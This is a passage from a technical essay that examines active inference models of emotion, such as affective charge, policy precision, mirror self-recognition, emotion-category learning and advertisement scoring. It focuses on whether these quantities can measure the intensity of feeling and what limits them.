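After strong contrary evidence, the hesitant agent in the top row has a smaller negative charge than the others. After weak contrary evidence, it has the largest negative charge, because its beliefs are easy to shift, while the confident agent in the bottom row has a charge of only −0.20. The confident agent also gets almost no positive charge from success, because it expected to succeed. A rat that has been taking the shortcut for a dozen trials should therefore get very little positive charge from the next piece of food, even though it is confident and its inferred state is positive.

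Treating charge as not yet a feeling fits the paper's own reading better than treating its size as the intensity of feeling. In the rat without a valence state, charge adjusts β, and there is no inferred feeling for it to strengthen. If the size of charge were the intensity of feeling, this rat would have had the most intense feelings despite having no representation of them. One could accept this and say that emotion reduces the impact of the events it registers, as good emotional regulation might.

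### In front of a mirror

The other simulation that uses this valence state concerns self-recognition. In the standard mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks a child's face and watches whether the child reaches for the mark on seeing their reflection. Children pass at around age two, and when they do, they also show negative affect towards their reflection, which researchers have interpreted as embarrassment, shyness or puzzlement. Bauermeister and Lanillos wanted a model that could explain both the recognition and the negative affect.

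Their agent chooses between looking at a wall, at a video of someone else's face, and at a "mirror". The agent has no body and the mirror isn't real, so looking at it means attending to its own facial expression. Its preference value is 3 for seeing itself happy, 3 for seeing itself neutral, and 0 for everything else. The higher level contains the valence state and a separate belief about the agent's mood, which can be happy, neutral or sad. Each experiment runs for eight trials of three observations.

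In the first experiment the agent is sad, but its higher-level belief that it is sad is only weakly linked to what it expects to see. It first watches the video of another face, which loosens its expectations about its own, and then tries the mirror. It sees itself frown, and the probability of the positive state falls. It goes back to the video and regains some confidence. Its true mood improves to neutral, and it returns to the mirror and smiles at itself for the rest of the run.

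In the second experiment the link is strong, so the agent fully expects to see a sad face. It stays with the video for longer and doesn't try the mirror until trial 4, when it sees the frown and has the same drop in valence. Its true mood later improves, but it misses the change because it expects sadness so strongly. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that such an agent avoids the mirror "altogether", when the agent only delays the visit.

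The modellers built part of the recovery in the first experiment into the simulation. The agent's true mood becomes happy when the probability of the positive state passes 70 per cent and sad when it drops below 30 per cent, provided the probability has moved by at least 15 per cent. A rise in valence can therefore make the agent smile, and seeing the smile in the mirror, which it likes, raises valence further. Bauermeister and Lanillos acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary. Their printed probabilities for how the valence state produces evidence can't be right, because each column contains 0.97 and 0.3, which add up to 1.27. The 0.3 is probably a misprint for 0.03.

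This model is useful for studying intensity because it separates sadness from valence. The drop in front of the mirror occurs because the agent learns something that changes its best plan. Bauermeister and Lanillos say the drop doesn't depend directly on whether the agent is happy or sad. An agent could therefore know it is sad and still have positive valence if it has a reliable plan. The curve they plot is the probability the agent assigns to its state being positive. A fall from, say, 0.7 to 0.4 means the agent has become less sure that its state is positive, but doesn't measure how bad the state is.

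### How bad fear feels

The rat has the same difficulty. Its valence state is either positive or negative, with no grades such as "slightly negative" or "unbearable". Its belief about that state can vary by degree, but the degrees measure how sure the rat is, so they fail the confidence test. A charge of −0.76 and a charge of −20 are both evidence for the same negative state, and once the rat is nearly certain of that state, a stronger charge can barely change its belief.

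Any measure of intensity in this model would therefore have to come from charge, which varies in degree. Hesp and colleagues expect negative charge to track how bad fear feels, and they suggest that extreme charge might inform an agent's inferences about its arousal. Both ideas can be tested, but the simulation doesn't test them.

Positive charge seems to fit at least one strong feeling, the pleasure of suddenly solving a problem. *Unveiling the Aha! moment* (Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck, 2026) simulates an agent that sorts cards by a hidden rule it has to discover. When the agent drops the rules it no longer needs from its model, its behaviour and confidence jump. There is also a brief rise in γ, which the agent updates with the same charge term. People describe such moments as sudden, confident and pleasurable, so a quantity that spikes and then fades matches them well. Doulfoukar and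 colleagues did not compare the height of the spike with how pleased anyone was.

Hesp and colleagues discuss three harder cases in which confidence and feeling don't seem to match: a prey animal in flight, an angry friend, and a fall without a parachute.

The fleeing prey may have no doubt about what to do, because running scores far better than any alternative. Precision (γ) can therefore be high while the animal is terrified, so it can't measure how good the animal feels. Charge is a better measure because it tracks how the escape is going. With G = (2, 4) for running and hiding, as before, charge is −0.76 if the predator gains ground and the evidence counts against running, and +0.20 if the predator falls behind. This is a plausible outline of panic and relief. But if the predator stays exactly three metres behind, and each glance back fits running and hiding equally well, charge stays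 at zero throughout the chase, even though the animal is presumably still afraid.

In the angry friend example, the charge depends on what the person had planned. Suppose Maya arrives expecting a pleasant dinner and finds that her friend is furious with her. This is evidence against her plan for the evening, so her charge is negative. Now suppose she expected the anger and came to apologize. Her friend's face confirms that an apology is the right plan, so her charge is positive, although she may feel just as bad about the quarrel. If she would have done the same thing whether or not her friend was angry, her policy beliefs don't change and her charge is zero. The same is true of any bad news that doesn't change a person's plans. Someone who learns that a distant relative has died may grieve deeply but have nothing to do differently, and so have no charge.

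The friend's anger may often disrupt other plans, such as next month's holiday, and a fuller model would then produce a negative charge there. But this explanation makes the account harder to test, because for almost any feeling we could propose some plan that the event disrupted.

**In the fall without a parachute**, no plan is any good. Suppose the skydiver can either pull the cord or do nothing. While she believes she has a parachute, these options score G = (2, 20). When she reaches for the cord and it isn't there, the evidence against pulling it is overwhelming. At γ = 1 her charge is about −18, close to the full gap between the two scores, as a measure of the shock of discovery should be.

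Then she recalculates, and both options now score 20. Charge becomes exactly zero whatever she observes next, because moving belief between two equally bad policies doesn't change the average. The same would be true if both scored 5 or 500. Adding a constant to every G never changes charge, so charge measures how much worse the agent's favoured plan has become relative to its alternatives and doesn't depend on how bad they all are.

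The valence state doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the shock leaves the skydiver with a probability of 0.01 that her state is positive, and she then has no further charge. The printed transition probabilities raise that to 0.31 after one trial, 0.45 after two and 0.53 after three. While still falling, she would think she was more likely to be in a good state than a bad one. Different transition probabilities could delay this for as long as the modeller liked, but none would make charge respond to the approaching ground, because the zero follows from how charge is defined.

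## What limits affective charge and policy precision

The skydiver's charge of −18 was close in size to the full gap between her two options, which is the limit whatever the evidence. Several such limits follow from the rat model's equations. Hesp and colleagues state only one, a pair of bounds on precision. The others below are derived here from their equations.

### Charge and the spread of G

Charge is the old average of G minus the new one, and the new average can't be lower than the best policy's G or higher than the worst policy's, so

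Ḡ₀ − G_max ≤ AC ≤ Ḡ₀ − G_min

where Ḡ₀ is the average before the evidence. The distance between the two ends is the spread of G, and no charge of either sign can exceed it.

In the example with G = (2, 4) and γ = 1, Ḡ₀ is 2.24, so charge lies between −1.76 and +0.24. It approaches these limits only when the evidence practically eliminates one of the policies. The limits also change if γ changes during the update, so these figures apply to the first round.

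The next table varies the gap between two policies, keeping γ at 1 and the habits equal.

| Gap in G | Most positive charge | Most negative charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.19 | −0.31 |
| 1.28 | +0.28 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +0.24 | −1.76 |
| 5 | +0.03 | −4.97 |
| 18 | +0.0000003 | −18.00 |

Negative charge grows with the gap, but positive charge peaks at 0.28 and then shrinks. The agent has little to gain from learning that the better policy is right when the gap is narrow, and it would have followed that policy anyway when the gap is wide. Making the food more and more attractive will therefore not keep increasing positive charge.

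The peak rises with the number of policies, because an agent with many options starts out less committed to the best one. For N policies with equal habits, the peak charge at γ = 1 is the number c that solves

c × exp(c + 1) = N − 1

When γ = 1, the peak c is 0.28 for two policies, 0.72 for five, 1.04 for nine and 2.63 for a hundred. At other values of γ, the peak is c/γ, or cβ. Habits that favour a bad policy also raise the peak, because they leave more room for a pleasant correction.

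The spread of G depends in turn on the preferences. As the preference probability of an outcome approaches zero, its logarithm approaches minus infinity, so the modeller can make the spread as large as they like. In one of their scripts, Smith and colleagues consider an agent that assigns a preference probability of 1 to the first of two outcomes and 0 to the second. One policy leads to the second outcome 18 per cent of the time, the other 50 per cent. Strictly, both policies are infinitely bad, but a program needs finite numbers, so the script adds exp(−16), about one ten-millionth, to each preference probability before taking the logarithm. The lowest possible log preference is then −16.

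With that floor, the risk part of G is 2.41 for the first policy and 7.31 for the second, a gap of 4.90. If we add exp(−32) instead, the gap becomes 10.02. The most negative charge the agent can have roughly doubles, although its situation is the same and the added constant exists only to prevent a numerical error. Anyone who reads charge as distress would have to conclude that the agent's worst possible distress had roughly doubled too.

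### Keeping β positive

The update β = β₀ − AC sets a second limit. Positive charge must stay below β₀, because a negative β would make γ negative too, and the agent would then prefer the policies it scores worst. Negative charge has no such limit, because it only increases β. If β₀ is 1, a charge of −9 lowers γ from 1 to 0.1, and a charge of −99 lowers it to 0.01.

Given the peaks calculated above, the first-round charge can't reach β₀ with equal habits and up to eight policies, whatever the preferences and the evidence. With nine or more policies it can, and the first limit might then matter, because an agent that made the whole correction in one step could end up with a negative β.

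The equation itself still has a positive solution in such cases. As β falls, the agent becomes more confident, and a more confident agent gets less charge from good news. When the update has settled, the charge is at most c times the settled β, and a little algebra turns this into a limit on precision:

γ ≤ (1 + c) γ₀

One observation can therefore raise an agent's confidence by at most 28 per cent if it has two policies with equal habits, and by at most 72 per cent if it has five. An observation can also remove almost all of the agent's confidence if the spread of G is wide enough.

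A program may not find the positive solution. The precision script by Smith and colleagues sets no lower limit on β, although its half-steps keep β positive in ordinary cases, including the two-policy example. But suppose we give it 100 policies with equal habits, one with G = 2 and the rest with G = 6, and an observation that fits the best policy 20 nats better than the others. The first-round charge is 2.58. Half of that is more than the starting β of 1, so β drops to −0.29. By the end of its 16 rounds, the script has settled on a precision of about −0.33. Strong evidence for the best policy would therefore make an agent with that precision plan to follow a worse one. The equation also has a solution at γ = 1.69, but the first step overshoots it.

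This script's failure shows that the programmer has to keep β positive once there are many policies. A floor of, say, 0.1 would also set a maximum precision of 10. The script is a teaching example, separate from the code that Hesp and colleagues released for the rat, so its failure isn't evidence that anything went wrong in the maze simulation.

### The two values of β

Hesp and colleagues state only one limit, which concerns the valence state. They set β to 0.5 in the positive state and 2.0 in the negative state, and describe the corresponding precisions, 2 and 0.5, as bounds.

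These numbers limit the rat's precision at the start of a trial, but not after an observation. A rat that is certain of the positive state starts with γ = 2. If it has two policies whose scores differ by 0.5, decisive evidence for the better one raises γ to 2.56. A rat that is certain of the negative state starts with γ = 0.5. If its policies score 2 and 4, the contrary evidence of 2 nats used earlier gives a charge of −0.92, and a single full correction then raises β to 2.92 and lowers γ to 0.34.

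The rat may also never reach the bounds at the start of a trial. With the transition probabilities that Bauermeister and Lanillos report, the rat begins each trial with a belief in the positive state between 0.3 and 0.8, however sure it was at the end of the last one. If it averages the two values of β according to that belief, β lies between 0.8 and 1.55, and γ lies between 0.65 and 1.25, which is less than half of its nominal range. The earlier example of this averaging used a belief of 0.9, which would require a positive state that lasted longer.

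### How much one bad event can prove

Charge affects the rat's next trial through its belief about the valence state. With β at 0.5 and 2.0, the printed formula makes the log evidence for the positive state over the negative one

ln [(1 − AC/2) / (1 − 2AC)]

The formula compares how the same charge, AC, would have changed precision from each starting point. It would multiply precision by 1/(1 − 2AC) if β started at 0.5, and by 1/(1 − AC/2) if β started at 2. The evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first factor to the second.

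| Charge | Log evidence for the positive state (nats) | Belief in the positive state, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.49 | +3.63 | 0.97 |
| +0.40 | +1.39 | 0.80 |
| +0.20 | +0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.76 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| −18 | −1.31 | 0.21 |
| Without limit | −1.39 | 0.20 |

As charge becomes more negative, the ratio inside the logarithm approaches 1/4. A single update can therefore favour the negative state by at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, however bad the event is. An agent that starts undecided will give the positive state a probability of at least 0.2 after one update.

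For good news, by contrast, the evidence grows without limit as charge approaches +0.5. A charge of +0.4 is already as strong evidence as an infinitely negative charge. The formula divides by zero at +0.5 and takes the logarithm of a negative number just above that. This is again because β must be positive, so an agent whose β started at 0.5 could not have subtracted a charge of 0.5 or more.

An agent with two policies and equal habits avoids this breakdown if its update has settled, because its charge can't exceed 0.22 times β₀, or 0.44 when β₀ is 2. With five policies, the charge can reach +0.5 when β₀ is about 1.2 or higher. So the formula is most likely to fail when a hesitant agent receives very good news, which should lift its mood.

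Bad news is weak evidence, so a single update cannot make a very confident agent believe the negative state is more likely. With the transition probabilities above, the agent starts a trial with odds of at most 4 to 1 in favour of the positive state. The worst possible charge divides the odds by 4, which would leave an agent that started at 4 to 1 undecided. Changing its belief any further would take a second bad update, or a trial that passed more than one charge up.

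The belief's drift back towards 0.6 between trials also limits how low a long run of negative updates can take it. Suppose an agent starts undecided and every trial brings one update with the most negative charge possible. Its belief in the positive state falls towards 0.12 after each update and recovers to 0.36 by the start of the next trial. The skydiver's belief of 0.01 in the last section was hypothetical, and an agent with these settings could not reach it if it started undecided.

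### Which limits belong to the equations

The next table sorts these limits into structural and set.

| Limit | Kind | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge can't exceed the spread of G | Structural | Nothing, though preferences determine the spread |
| Positive charge is smaller than β₀ in any valid update | Structural | Nothing |
| One settled update multiplies γ by at most 1 + c | Structural | The number of policies, and habits |
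| Log preferences stop at −16 in the tutorial code | Set | The small constant inside the logarithm |
| γ starts a trial between 0.5 and 2 | Set | The two values of β |
| Bad news favours the negative state by at most ln 4 | Mixed | The ratio between the two values of β |
| Belief drifts to 0.6 without charge | Set | The transition probabilities |

The ln 4 limit comes partly from the formula and partly from the modeller's choice of β values. The formula always caps the evidence from bad news at the logarithm of the ratio of the larger β to the smaller. With values of 0.1 and 10, the cap would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and one disaster could take an undecided agent to a belief of 0.01.

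The asymmetry between good and bad news is also structural, because positive charge has a ceiling relative to β and negative charge doesn't. We can't yet conclude that the agent's bad feelings can be stronger than its good ones, because charge may be a poor measure of feeling even if it has no ceiling, and there is a problem with its units.

### Changing the scale of G

Suppose we multiply every policy's expected free energy, G, by a constant k and divide the policy precision, γ, by k. The product γG stays the same, so the agent has the same policy beliefs before it sees the evidence. The variational free energies don't change either, so it has the same beliefs afterwards and makes each choice with the same probability. But affective charge, which multiplies the change in belief by G, is k times as large.

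With k = 10, our two policies score 20 and 40, γ is 0.1 and β is 10. The supporting evidence now produces a charge of +2.0 instead of +0.20, and the contrary evidence produces −7.6 instead of −0.76. We can't detect this difference from learning, because the supporting evidence lowers β from 10 to 8 instead of from 1 to 0.8, and precision rises by 25 per cent in both cases. If we also multiply the β of each valence state by 10, the agent draws the same conclusions about its valence, and the two versions behave alike for as long as we run them.

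Raw charge therefore fails the units test in an agent whose scores are on an arbitrary scale. An observer could watch the two versions indefinitely and have no grounds for saying that one had charges ten times as large as the other's.

The ratio of charge to β survives the change, since both quantities grow by the same factor. Rearranging the update equation shows what the ratio measures:

AC/β₀ = 1 − β/β₀

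The ratio is the proportion by which β falls. A ratio of +0.2 means that β has fallen by a fifth, and a ratio of −1 means that β has doubled and the agent's precision has halved. The ratio is always below 1, but it has no lower limit unless something limits the spread of G.

The ratio does not depend on the units of G, but it also leaves out the stakes, because it measures only the proportional change in the agent's confidence. It gives the same value for a chess player who has just found a flaw in her plan and a climber whose rope has just come loose, as long as both lose half of their precision. The climber stands to lose more, and charge reflected that difference only through the scale of G. Someone who wants intensity to reflect the stakes therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale of G over another.

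### What information does to the scale

The scale of expected free energy (G) is partly fixed by its information gain term, whose size depends on the probabilities in the agent's model and not on its preferences. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats of information in any agent that uses this formula. If a modeller multiplied all of G by 10, the same toss would count as 6.9 nats, and the term would no longer be an information gain.

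The modeller is free to multiply the preferences without multiplying the information gain, but this can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose an animal can grab some food at once or look around first. Grabbing is better by 0.3 nats of log preference, but looking brings 0.5 nats of information, so looking is better by 0.2 nats overall. At γ = 1, the animal looks with a probability of 0.55. If the modeller doubles the preferences and halves γ, grabbing is better by 0.6 nats of log preference while looking still brings 0.5 nats of information. Grabbing is now better by 0.1 nats overall, and the probability of looking falls to 0.49. The same change made no difference in the corridor only because both rooms offered the same information.

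The agent gives one nat of preference the same weight as one nat of expected information, so an observer could infer the strength of its preferences from how much food it gives up to learn something. This also gives charge a meaningful unit. In the agent's planning, a charge of −18 nats is as large a loss as forgoing the results of 26 coin tosses.

That comparison also shows why the scale is only partly fixed. The scale may describe how the agent trades one good for another, but few people would accept that 26 coin tosses measure the horror of falling without a parachute. Comparing two agents requires assuming that a nat of information matters equally to both, which the equation does by giving information a weight of 1 in every agent. Replacing that 1 with an adjustable weight, to represent more and less curious animals, would make the scale arbitrary again.

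### Estimating preferences and precision from choices

For the same reason, the strength of a real person's preferences is hard to measure separately from their precision. Smith and colleagues provide a script that fits an active inference agent to people's choices in a game with wins, losses and an optional hint. It searches for the parameter values that make the choices most probable, with a penalty for values far from a prior guess. The researcher can let both β and the strength of the preference for winning vary. The prior guess is 1 for β and 5 for the preference. Both priors have a variance of 1/4 on a logarithmic scale, so a value about 1.65 times the guess is one standard deviation away.

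In a simpler game without hints, where players either win or get nothing, the choices determine only the preference divided by β, provided precision doesn't need to be separated from any other source of randomness. If that ratio is 20, a preference of 20 with β = 1 and a preference of 5 with β = 0.25 both fit perfectly. The penalty for departing from the prior guesses is smallest when the two parameters share the departure equally, so the fit would return a preference of 10 and β = 0.5. A reader would see two estimates, but the choices determined only their ratio, and the split between them came from the prior guesses.

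The hint makes separate estimates possible in principle. In the script's game, a win at the third step has half the preference value of a win at the second, so a player who spends a step on the hint gives up part of the prize for information. How often people take the hint shows how strongly they want to win relative to how much they want to know, and how consistently they choose shows their precision. The choices of someone who always takes the hint, or never does, are much less informative. The script can also fit a third parameter, action precision, which makes the final choice of action more or less random and so can partly substitute for γ.

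Researchers can test whether a task separates the parameters through parameter recovery, which means simulating players with known values, fitting the model to their choices and checking whether the fitted values match the known ones. *Code and data for "An Active Inference Model of Trust Game Behavior"* includes software for doing this in a game where players decide how far to trust a partner. Good recovery in one game doesn't guarantee it in another, since the games may differ in how much there is to learn and what players give up to learn it.

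Recovery also relies on simulated players who obey the equations, including the weight of 1 on information, and real people might not obey them. If someone takes the hint often because she is unusually curious, the fitted model can match her choices only with weaker preferences and a higher precision. Her calculated charges would then be too small, and a researcher who read them as the strength of her feelings would underestimate how much she cares about winning.

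## Models that treat feeling as a category to be recognised

Charge and the rate of change of free energy vary by degree. Another kind of model starts from the names people give their emotions, and has the agent work out which name applies. The main example is *Simulating Emotions*, by Ryan Smith, Thomas Parr and Karl Friston (2019). The agent in this model is always sad, afraid, angry or happy, and it infers which from signals about its body and situation, much as the corridor agent infers where the food is.

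The agent has five sources of information, each with two possible readings. This is what each emotion usually produces:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Urge | Situation | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Unpleasant | Either | Avoid | Social rejection | Self |
| Afraid | Unpleasant | High | Avoid | Either | Other |
| Angry | Unpleasant | High | Approach | Social rejection | Other |
| Happy | Pleasant | Either | Either | Crowded event | Either |

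Smith, Parr and Friston chose these links mainly so that the emotions would overlap, and they warn against taking the details too seriously. The model takes valence and arousal as inputs and doesn't explain where they come from. The researchers suggest that valence may reflect changes in confidence about how to act, as affective charge does, but they leave that for later work.

### One trial

A trial has six time points. The agent starts with no information, and at each step it either attends to one of the five sources or reports an emotion. It gets a precise reading only from the source it attends to, and it can consult at most four before reporting. It then learns whether its report was correct, and it prefers to be correct. At first, information gain dominates its expected free energy, so it keeps consulting sources. It reports an emotion once consulting another source would add little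 information.

In the published example the agent is angry. It attends to valence, then to blame, then to its urge to approach or avoid, and reports anger. We can reconstruct its reasoning by giving each usual reading a probability of 0.99, and each "either" a probability of 0.5. (The 0.99 is in line with the simulated data, in which only about 1 per cent of happy trials involved social rejection.)

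| Latest observation | Sad | Afraid | Angry | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Unpleasant | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.003 |
| Someone else is to blame | 0.005 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.003 |
| Urge to approach | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.987 | 0.003 |

The agent never checks its arousal. With these probabilities, checking valence at the start is worth 0.51 nats of information, while checking arousal is worth only 0.19, the least of the five. Once the agent has narrowed the choice to fear or anger, checking arousal is worth almost nothing, because both emotions usually come with high arousal. The agent can therefore be nearly certain that it is angry without knowing how aroused it is.

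### Certainty and strength

The 0.987 in the last row is the probability that the agent is angry, and it would be the same for mild irritation and for rage. The category "angry" has no degrees, so the closest thing to a measure of intensity is the arousal signal, which is either high or low. In the paper's illustration, lying lethargically in bed and crying intensely both fall under the same hidden state, sadness.

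The probability of sadness therefore fails the confidence test, and it can even go down as sadness gets worse. Suppose Ana is mildly sad on Monday, with a slow heartbeat, and severely sad on Friday, when she sobs and her heart races. On both days she feels unpleasant, wants to avoid people and blames herself. The same probabilities give:

| What Ana has attended to | Probability of sadness, Monday | Probability of sadness, Friday |
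|---|---|---|
| Valence, urge and arousal | 0.975 | 0.333 |
| Valence, urge, arousal and blame | 0.997 | 0.978 |

On Friday, before she considers blame, Ana gives fear a probability of 0.66, so she would misreport her worst sadness as fear. Considering blame corrects the mistake, but she is still less certain than she was on Monday. If her severe sadness were the lethargic kind, with a slow heartbeat, all her signals would be the same as on Monday, so she would be equally certain. Her certainty depends on how well the signals separate sadness from the other three emotions.

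The probability of sadness can't exceed 1. This structural limit applies to how sure the agent can be that it is sad, but not to how sad it could feel.

A modeller could represent strength by replacing the single state "sad" with three states, for slight, moderate and severe sadness. The agent would then infer an emotion's strength as well as its kind. Strength would still be distinct from certainty, since an agent that gives slight and severe sadness equal probability infers the same average strength as one that is sure its sadness is moderate. The modeller would also fix the top of the scale by choosing the number of grades.

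### Learning what the emotions are

Smith, Parr and Friston were mainly interested in emotional awareness, the ability to recognise and understand one's own feelings. To simulate a childhood, they gave the agent four blank categories, each of which predicted every signal equally. The agent then went through 200 trials that alternated between the emotions, with 50 trials for each. After every trial it updated a running count of which signals went with which state. Its accuracy rose to 100 per cent, with minor fluctuations.

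Learning depended on emotions producing consistent signals and staying stable during a trial. Smith, Parr and Friston controlled each condition with a precision parameter, which they set to 2 in the successful run. Learning began to fail when they lowered the consistency parameter to 1.5 or the stability parameter to 0.5. At lower values, accuracy fell towards zero.

They also tested whether an agent that had learned three emotions over 150 trials of "childhood" could learn a fourth as an "adult". It could learn either anger or sadness, although its accuracy on the other emotions dropped for a while. Learning happiness disrupted its recognition of sadness, which it hadn't fully mastered. Extending childhood to 225 trials prevented this.

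The agent failed to learn fear in 200 further trials. Its concepts of anger and sadness already explained most of what fear produces, and it had come to expect anger. On one trial it noticed social rejection and that someone else was to blame, and it reported anger without checking its urge, which was to avoid. A run of 100 trials containing only fear solved the problem, though it temporarily disrupted happiness. With 600 mixed trials instead of 200, accuracy on fear reached only 40 to 80 per cent.

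A childhood dominated by one emotion also impaired later learning. In one run, the agent experienced fear 50 times more often than the other emotions, and then had 200 balanced trials. It ended with 100 per cent accuracy for fear and sadness, 45 per cent for happiness and zero for anger. After a childhood dominated by sadness, another agent scored 95 per cent for sadness, 55 per cent for both fear and anger, and zero for happiness. These results varied a lot between runs, so the exact figures matter less than the general difficulty with later learning.

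Even agents that already had precise concepts made mistakes when they had poor habits of attention. Smith, Parr and Friston made agents 50 times more likely to attend to some sources than to others, and tested each on ten trials per emotion.

| Habit of attention | Sad | Afraid | Angry | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation and blame | 100% | 10% | 100% | 60% |
| Valence and arousal | 100% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
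| Arousal and urge | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The agent in the middle row attends to valence and arousal, the two axes of the circumplex. It has trouble telling fear from anger because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, and it doesn't habitually check whether it has an urge to flee or to confront someone.

All these percentages measure how often the agent's report matches the category the simulation assigned. Agents that developed with the bottom row's habit learned roughly two concepts, one for wanting to approach and one for wanting to avoid. Such an agent has few concepts for its feelings, but nothing in the model implies that the feelings are weak, and a person who can't tell fear from sadness may likewise be in great distress.

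### Recognising emotion in someone else

The same kind of inference could be used to recognise another person's emotions from their face or voice. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* (Demekas, Parr and Friston, 2020) proposes devices that would do this, but it contains no simulation and reports no test of a device. As evidence that the approach could work, it cites the 100 per cent accuracy in *Simulating Emotions*, where the agent recognised its own emotions from signals that the modellers had already sorted into two levels.

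Demekas and colleagues describe three "waves" of technology. The first is the deep learning of the time, which classifies images of faces. In the second wave, a device would have a generative model of the user's emotions and would act to reduce its uncertainty, for example by smiling at the user and watching the response. In the third wave, the device and the user would each learn to predict the other, and the device might steer both towards a preferred state such as calm.

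Demekas and colleagues treat emotions as discrete for simplicity, but accept that people can feel mixtures and that a position in a continuous space may be more realistic. A device could also discover its own categories by finding the simplest set that accurately explains the data. It would then distinguish "sad" from "very sad" only if doing so improved its predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. The device would also have to allow for culture. People in different cultures gesture and stress their words with different intensity, as Demekas and colleagues note, so a restrained gesture might accompany a strong feeling.

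### Scoring advertisements

*Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements* (Ushio, Onishi and Yanagisawa, 2026) uses numbers instead of emotion categories and applies them to what a viewer sees and hears. Its main data are 1,059 Japanese television food advertisements, each 15 seconds long. AI models for images and text check every scene for features such as a logo, a close-up or a catchphrase. A statistical model with five hidden states then learns which features tend to occur together and in what order.

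The model stands in for a viewer. If q(s) is its belief about the hidden state before a scene, q′(s) its belief afterwards, and o the features of the scene, the scores are:

Pleasantness = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / q′(s)]

Bayesian surprise = Σ q′(s) ln [q′(s) / q(s)]

Uncertainty = −Σ q′(s) ln p(o | s)

Ushio and colleagues treat both Bayesian surprise and uncertainty as measures of felt surprise. They define pleasantness as the fall in free energy when the viewer recognises the scene. This definition follows Joffily and Coricelli, as well as *Free energy model of emotional valence in dual-process perceptions* (2022), an earlier paper from Yanagisawa's group. When the corridor agent smelled food, pleasantness by this formula was 0.22 nats, Bayesian surprise was 0.19 and uncertainty was 0.50.

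For habituation, Ushio and colleagues show the model the same advertisement five times and let it learn after each viewing:

Decay rate = Σ [M₁(c) − M₅(c)] / Σ M₁(c)

M₁(c) is any of the three scores for scene c at the first viewing, M₅(c) is the same score at the fifth, and the sums run over all scenes. A decay rate of 0.6 means the total has fallen by 60 per cent. Each score's highest value, final-scene value and skewness are also recorded, since people tend to judge an experience by its peak and its end.

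Sorting the food advertisements by these summaries produced three groups:

| Pattern | Advertisements | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain stimulus | 311 | Low pleasantness and Bayesian surprise, with a marked peak in uncertainty |
| Sustained high emotion | 359 | High on most measures |
| Momentary peak and decay | 389 | Pleasantness drops sharply with repeated viewing |

The groups overlap heavily, scoring 0.11 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. Ushio and colleagues re-sorted the advertisements after changing the number of hidden states and the strength of the model's starting assumptions. Agreement with the original groups ranged from 0.20 to 0.62, where 1 means identical groups and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They call this moderate stability, but at the lower end many advertisements must have changed groups.

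The links between features and scores were steadier and barely changed with the settings. For sound, they were almost the same in five further sets of food, cosmetics and car advertisements, but for images the similarity between sets fell as low as 0.36.

Longer advertisements more often showed "sustained high emotion". This may partly result from using peak scores. A 30-second food advertisement averages about 13 scenes and a 15-second one about 9, and the highest of 13 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 9.

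No viewers rated these advertisements for the study, so the scores describe the advertisements, or at most an imagined viewer who has seen nothing but similar advertisements. The pleasantness score rose when a scene presented the brand, but this means only that the brand shifted the model's beliefs. Because the imagined viewer has no preferences and the score can't be negative, a scene of rotting food could score as highly pleasant if it was informative enough.

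### Whether the scores have a maximum

The decay rate can't exceed 1, because a response can't fall by more than its whole amount. The pleasantness score has no such natural maximum. Suppose the viewer starts undecided between two hidden states and a scene favours one of them:

| Belief in the favoured state afterwards | Pleasantness (nats) | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
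| 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.999999 | 6.21 | 0.69 |

Bayesian surprise levels off at ln 2, the information needed to settle an even choice between two states. It could be higher if the viewer had first thought the favoured state unlikely. Pleasantness, however, keeps growing as the other state approaches impossibility. Going from 99 per cent certainty to near-total certainty almost quadruples it, though few viewers would notice the difference. The formula for pleasantness therefore also mixes up certainty and strength.

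A scene's pleasantness can't exceed the negative logarithm of its lowest probability under any hidden state. If that probability is one in 10,000, the ceiling is 9.2 nats. Ushio and colleagues give every combination of features a small starting weight, which keeps these probabilities above zero and the ceiling finite. Its value depends on the starting weights and the advertisements in the collection.

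An earlier paper by Yanagisawa, Kawamata and Ueda, *Modeling Emotions Associated With Novelty at Variable Uncertainty Levels* (2019), used Bayesian surprise as a measure of arousal, which it equates with intensity. Nine young men watched videos of someone striking a percussion instrument, followed by either the right sound or a wrong one. The model predicted that an unfamiliar instrument would cause more surprise than a familiar one when the sound was right, and less when it was wrong. The men's ratings on a four-point scale followed this pattern, and so did a brain response linked to surprise. This is better evidence than the advertisements provide, but it has a similar limit, since it supports an ordering of four conditions and doesn't show that twice the information gain feels twice as surprising.

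To model valence, Yanagisawa and colleagues added a reward curve and an aversion curve, so that moderate novelty feels good and extreme novelty feels bad. The modeller chooses the height at which each curve levels off, and so fixes the maximum pleasure and displeasure. The team did not test the valence part of the model. A later study of butterfly shapes, *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential* (Yanagisawa, 2020), found that beauty peaked at a middle level of novelty and complexity combined.

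Yanagisawa (2021), in *Free-Energy Model of Emotion Potential*, equated the potential for arousal with surprisal, the free energy that remains after perception. When the probabilities are Gaussian, surprisal grows with the square of the prediction error and has no ceiling. Yanagisawa and Honda (2025), in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, considered such unlimited growth unrealistic for the two information gains, because people have limited cognitive resources. They added a small constant, ε, to the probability of every observation to represent neurons that fire without any stimulus. The agent then treats an extreme observation as noise and hardly changes its beliefs. As the prediction error grows, pleasantness and Bayesian surprise both rise to a peak and then fall back to zero.

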